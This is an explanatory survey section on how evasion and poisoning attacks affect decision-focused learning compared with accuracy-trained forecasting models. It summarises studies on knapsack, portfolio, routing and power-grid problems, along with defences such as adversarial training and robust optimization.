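Small changes to a model's inputs or training data can make its decisions much worse, whether it was trained for decision quality or for prediction accuracy. It is less clear which kind of model is easier to attack, because few studies test both in the same way. One study that did, using an opponent who raises road costs, found that ordinary DFL did worse than accuracy training in two of four settings and much better in another.

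### Two ways to tamper with an input

The fast gradient sign method is a simple evasion attack. It works out whether raising each input feature would raise or lower a chosen loss, then moves every feature by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

altered features = z + ε · sign(slope of the loss with respect to z)

The attacker can try to increase either prediction error or regret. Suppose road A takes 4.5 minutes and road B takes 5.5, and a model predicts 5 and 6. The attacker can raise one of two features. The first adds 1 minute to both forecasts, and the second adds 0.6 to A's forecast and subtracts 0.6 from B's. The attacker raises the first feature to increase prediction error. The forecasts become 6 and 7, each 1.5 minutes too high, but the driver still takes A. The attacker raises the second feature to increase regret. The forecasts become 5.6 and 5.4, so the driver takes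 B and loses a minute, even though B's forecast is now more accurate.

As in training, exact regret usually has no slope to follow, so an attack on regret needs a surrogate.

In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Yehya Farhat used both attacks on ten decision-focused methods, with an accuracy-trained model as the baseline. The attacks moved each feature by 0.01, 0.1 or 0.15. There were three problems:

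- **Knapsack:** the items are 48 half-hours of Irish electricity data, and a linear model predicts their values.
- **Portfolio:** a linear model predicts simulated returns, and the optimizer maximizes return within a risk limit.
- **Warcraft:** a neural network reads an image of a map and predicts the cost of crossing each square, and the optimizer finds the cheapest path.

On the knapsack problem, the models with the lowest initial regret were the most robust to attacks that targeted prediction error and the least robust to attacks that targeted regret. The models with the highest initial regret showed the opposite pattern. On the portfolio problem, the attacks hardly worsened any model's decisions, and on the Warcraft maps nearly all the models were fairly robust.

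Farhat suggests that models with low regret have learned what matters for the decision, so an attack that ignores decisions does them little harm. In this account, an attack that targets regret can do more damage to them because they start close to the best decision. A simpler explanation for the greater damage may be that Farhat measures robustness by how little a model's results change from its own starting point, not by how good those results are, so a model that starts with poor decisions has less room to get worse.

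### Are good decisions from inaccurate forecasts easier to break?

Farhat's main hypothesis is that a model is more vulnerable if it reaches good decisions through predictions that are far from the truth. Prediction errors were large on the knapsack problem, where the attacks did the most harm, and small on the other two problems. On the Warcraft maps, a method called MAP had the largest prediction error, and both attacks harmed it the most.

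The comparison between problems is weak evidence, partly because Farhat measured prediction error in raw units. An item's value in the knapsack problem is an electricity price multiplied by a weight of 3, 5 or 7, while a typical return in the portfolio problem is about 0.1. Errors would look smaller for portfolios even if the forecasts were no better. Portfolio regret is also in raw units, so small changes in regret may not be small relative to the returns.

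The attacks also differed in strength. For the attack on regret, Farhat took the gradient from each method's own surrogate. If that gradient is a poor guide, the attack is weak and the model looks robust. The accuracy-trained model has no decision loss of its own, so it faced only the attack on prediction error. But an attacker doesn't have to use the loss that trained the model. The gradient of SPO+ can be computed for any model that predicts costs, and using it on all eleven models would have given a fairer comparison. (Both attacks also use the true costs, which a real attacker would rarely know before the decision.)

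An inaccurate forecast is not necessarily fragile either. In the earlier three-route example, the true costs were 4, 6 and 9, and the decision-trained model predicted 1, 20 and 10. An attacker who can shift each predicted cost by up to 1.5 could make route 2 look best even in a perfect forecast, by changing 4 and 6 to 5.5 and 4.5. The same attacker could not change the decision-trained model's choice, because its predicted cost for route 1 is 9 below the next lowest. A forecast of 5, 5.1 and 9 is more accurate than the decision-trained model's and also has no regret, but shifting the first two costs by 0.1 in opposite directions would change the choice.

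A decision is better protected when its predicted lead is large relative to how strongly the forecasts respond to the inputs. SPO+ gives some protection because, unlike exact regret, it requires the predicted lead to be at least half the true lead in a single case. Stable forecasts alone are not enough. MAP's forecasts were among the least changed by attacks on the Warcraft maps, but its decisions suffered most.

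*Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* provides a more direct test, because the accuracy-trained and decision-focused models face the same opponent. The opponent knows each model's forecasts and adds delays to five roads. The traveller sees the delays, adds them to the forecasts and picks a route. The opponent doesn't tamper with the models' inputs, but can exploit forecast errors that were harmless before the delays were added.

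Suppose path 2 is faster than path 1 by 4 units of time, and the opponent adds a delay of 3 to it. Path 2 is still faster by 1. A model trained with SPO+ may predict an advantage of only 2.2 before the delay, since that is more than half the true advantage. With the delay, path 2 then appears slower by 0.8, so the traveller takes path 1 and travels for 1 unit longer than necessary.

The experiments used a grid of 40 roads with a linear model, and the road network of Anaheim, California, with a small neural network. A higher degree means that the true costs are more strongly curved:

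| Network | Degree | Ordinary DFL without an opponent | Ordinary DFL against the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3 | Similar to accuracy training | Similar on average, but less consistent |
| Grid | 8 | Lower regret | Regret about 13 points higher |
| Anaheim | 10 | Lower regret | Higher regret |
| Anaheim | 12 | Regret at least 70 points lower | Regret about 100 points lower |

In the second and third rows, DFL starts out better than accuracy training but ends up worse, as the hypothesis predicts. In the last row, the accuracy-trained model starts out so poor that DFL keeps a large lead.

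The defence mentioned earlier, training on costs that already include delays, helped on the grid at degree 8. Its regret was about 3 points lower than that of accuracy training with random delays and 6 points lower with the most harmful ones. But on the Anaheim network at degree 10, accuracy training still did better than both versions, so the defence does not always restore DFL's advantage.

### Training against altered inputs

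Adversarial training applies the same idea to the inputs by altering the training data in the most harmful way it can find, then training the model on the result. The *E2E-AT* method of Xu and colleagues does this for both the inputs and the optimization problem, using a loss that mixes ordinary and worst cases.

The test used a small simulated power grid. A neural network forecasts electricity demand from weather data, and the operator sets each generator's output accordingly. Once actual demand is known, the operator corrects any mismatch at extra cost. Cutting off customers costs far more than storing a surplus.

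The input attack shifts each weather feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.03. The other attack changes the electrical properties of each power line by up to 15 per cent, which alters how power flows through the grid. Such changes also happen without an attacker. The table gives the cost under the worst changes that a gradient search could find:

| Training | No changes | Inputs altered | Lines altered | Both altered |
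|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DFL | 202 | 1,792 | 3,468 | 5,214 |
| Accuracy, with altered inputs | 437 | 1,126 | 3,882 | 4,624 |
| DFL, with altered inputs | 239 | 1,022 | 3,221 | 4,507 |
| DFL, with altered lines | 214 | 1,435 | 453 | 1,502 |
| DFL, with both altered | 275 | 1,226 | 496 | 1,274 |
| DFL, with both altered, plus ordinary cases | 239 | 978 | 508 | 1,054 |

(The last row gives the two kinds of case equal weight. The three rows directly above it appear under α = 1, which according to the formula given earlier means ordinary training only. Their results look like training on altered cases alone, so the table probably uses α the other way round.)

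Ordinary DFL has the lowest cost when nothing changes, but its cost rises almost ninefold when the inputs are altered. Adversarial training for accuracy limits that increase but does not protect against altered lines, because prediction error does not depend on the lines. Decision-focused adversarial training can adjust the forecasts so that the resulting generator settings also work on altered lines. Its cost when nothing changes is only slightly higher than that of ordinary DFL (214 compared with 202).

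Training on altered lines also helps against random changes. When the lines varied randomly by up to 15 per cent, ordinary DFL had a cost of 656, compared with about 220 for the model trained on the largest line changes.

Among models adversarially trained on inputs, the decision-focused one in the table had lower costs than the accuracy-trained one under every attack tested, but the gap was small under the strongest combined attack. Xu and colleagues did not include a model trained for accuracy on unaltered data, so their results show that ordinary DFL can be fragile, but not that it is more fragile than ordinary accuracy training.

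The search may also miss the worst attack. Xu and colleagues show how to find the worst attack on inputs exactly. They use yes-or-no variables to record whether each unit in their network is on and whether each constraint in the optimizer is active, which turns the search into an integer program that a solver can finish. On 15 test cases, the exact attacks did more damage than those from a 30-step gradient search, so the figures in the table probably understate the possible damage. The method cannot check the attacks on power lines, because there the altered quantity multiplies the decision.

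Adversarial training normally takes much more computation than ordinary training. With seven search steps per update, it has to solve the optimization problems eight times as often. Xu and colleagues avoid the extra work by reusing each gradient to update both the attack and the model.

Caunhye and colleagues instead make the optimizer robust. An error δ in the features of a linear model shifts its forecast by Bδ, where B is the matrix of coefficients. To keep training convex, they replace Bδ with a direct shift in the costs, of size at most λ. The optimizer then minimizes the predicted cost plus λ times a measure of the decision's size, much like the robust optimizer of Tan and colleagues.

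Fixing λ in advance leaves out part of the danger, because training then does not favor smaller coefficients, which make the forecast less sensitive to feature errors. A feature error of 0.1 moves the forecast by 1 if the coefficient is 10, but by only 0.1 if it is 1. The loss also compares the model's decision with the one the same cautious optimizer would make given the true costs, so it does not measure how much the caution itself worsens the decision. Caunhye and colleagues report consistent improvements over standard methods in experiments on a network flow problem.

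Any such defence needs a limit on how much the attacker can change, and one way to set it is by how much change would go unnoticed. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) studies factories that adjust their electricity use to a price forecast. It sets the limit at an attack rate of 0.1, above which the altered inputs become too easy to spot. That judgement is based on plots of the inputs, and an automatic detector might catch smaller changes.

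### Poisoning the training data

A poisoning attack can change a model's decisions without altering the inputs it later receives. Suppose a hospital's demand for beds is always twice a flu index. Its records show 2 beds at an index of 1 and 4 beds at an index of 2. An attacker adds 0.2 to both index values and leaves the bed numbers unchanged. A least-squares line through the origin now has a slope of about 1.78 instead of 2. When the index later reaches 5, the model predicts about 8.9 beds instead of 10.

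Kinsey, Wong and colleagues (2023) designed poisoning attacks on both accuracy-trained and decision-focused models in *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making*, which followed a preliminary workshop paper in 2022. The attacker can shift the features of every training case within set limits, and aims to cause a bad decision in a particular later case.

To find the best shifts, the attacker has to know how the decision responds to the training data. Kinsey (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making*, breaks this into three steps: how the decision responds to the forecast, how the forecast responds to the model's parameters, and how the parameters respond to the data. The last step is the hard one, because the parameters come out of a long training process. The attack replays that process and tracks the effect of the shifts through every update:

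new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the training loss

The gradient in this formula is simple for an accuracy-trained model. For a decision-focused model, it already includes how the decision responds to the forecast in every training case. The attacker has to differentiate that response again at every update, which takes a lot of computation and lets small numerical errors build up.

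Kinsey and colleagues tested the attacks on simulated problems with 250 or 750 training cases, on portfolios of 50 American stocks, and on a matching problem based on citations between scientific papers. Direct attacks on decision-focused models worked in some of the simulated problems but were unreliable. Giving the attacker more freedom often made the attack less effective. Loosening the limits cannot weaken the best possible attack, since every earlier attack is still allowed, so the search must have missed better ones. The failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that the models are robust.

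An attacker can also avoid the difficult computation by building poisoned data to harm an accuracy-trained model instead. This data often harmed a decision-focused model trained on it too, though less consistently for portfolios. Kinsey used a technique that works well against image classifiers to build attacks on a third model, which produced decisions directly without an optimizer. These attacks barely harmed even that model and did not transfer reliably.

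In the portfolio and matching problems, direct attacks lowered the performance of decision-focused models more than that of accuracy-trained models. Kinsey and colleagues think this is probably because the decision-focused models performed better to start with. In the matching problem, decision-focused models scored between 2.65 and 4.59 without an attack, compared with 2.37 to 2.90 for accuracy-trained models. The larger drop therefore does not necessarily mean that decision-focused models performed worse under attack.

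Researchers have done less work on defences against poisoning. The reweighting method of Zhang and colleagues relies on a small set of clean records, and it might help if the attacker cannot tamper with them. But they tested it on random label errors, while these attacks change the features and aim to cause a particular bad decision.

Kinsey also describes a defence for rangers who learn from records of past poaching when one clever poacher chooses targets to teach them the wrong pattern. Suppose targets are worth between 1 and 5, this poacher makes one attack for every four by others, and the average value of all recorded attacks is 3.4. If the clever poacher always chose targets worth 5, the others averaged 3.0. If the clever poacher always chose targets worth 1, the others averaged 4.0. The rangers therefore know that the other poachers' average lies between 3.0 and 4.0, and they can plan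 patrols for the worst behaviour in that range.

In simulations, this defence gave the rangers much better results than assuming the records were accurate, even when the range was wide. It requires a good estimate of how much of the data the attacker controls. It also remains untested with DFL, because the rangers' model was trained to fit the records rather than to make good decisions.
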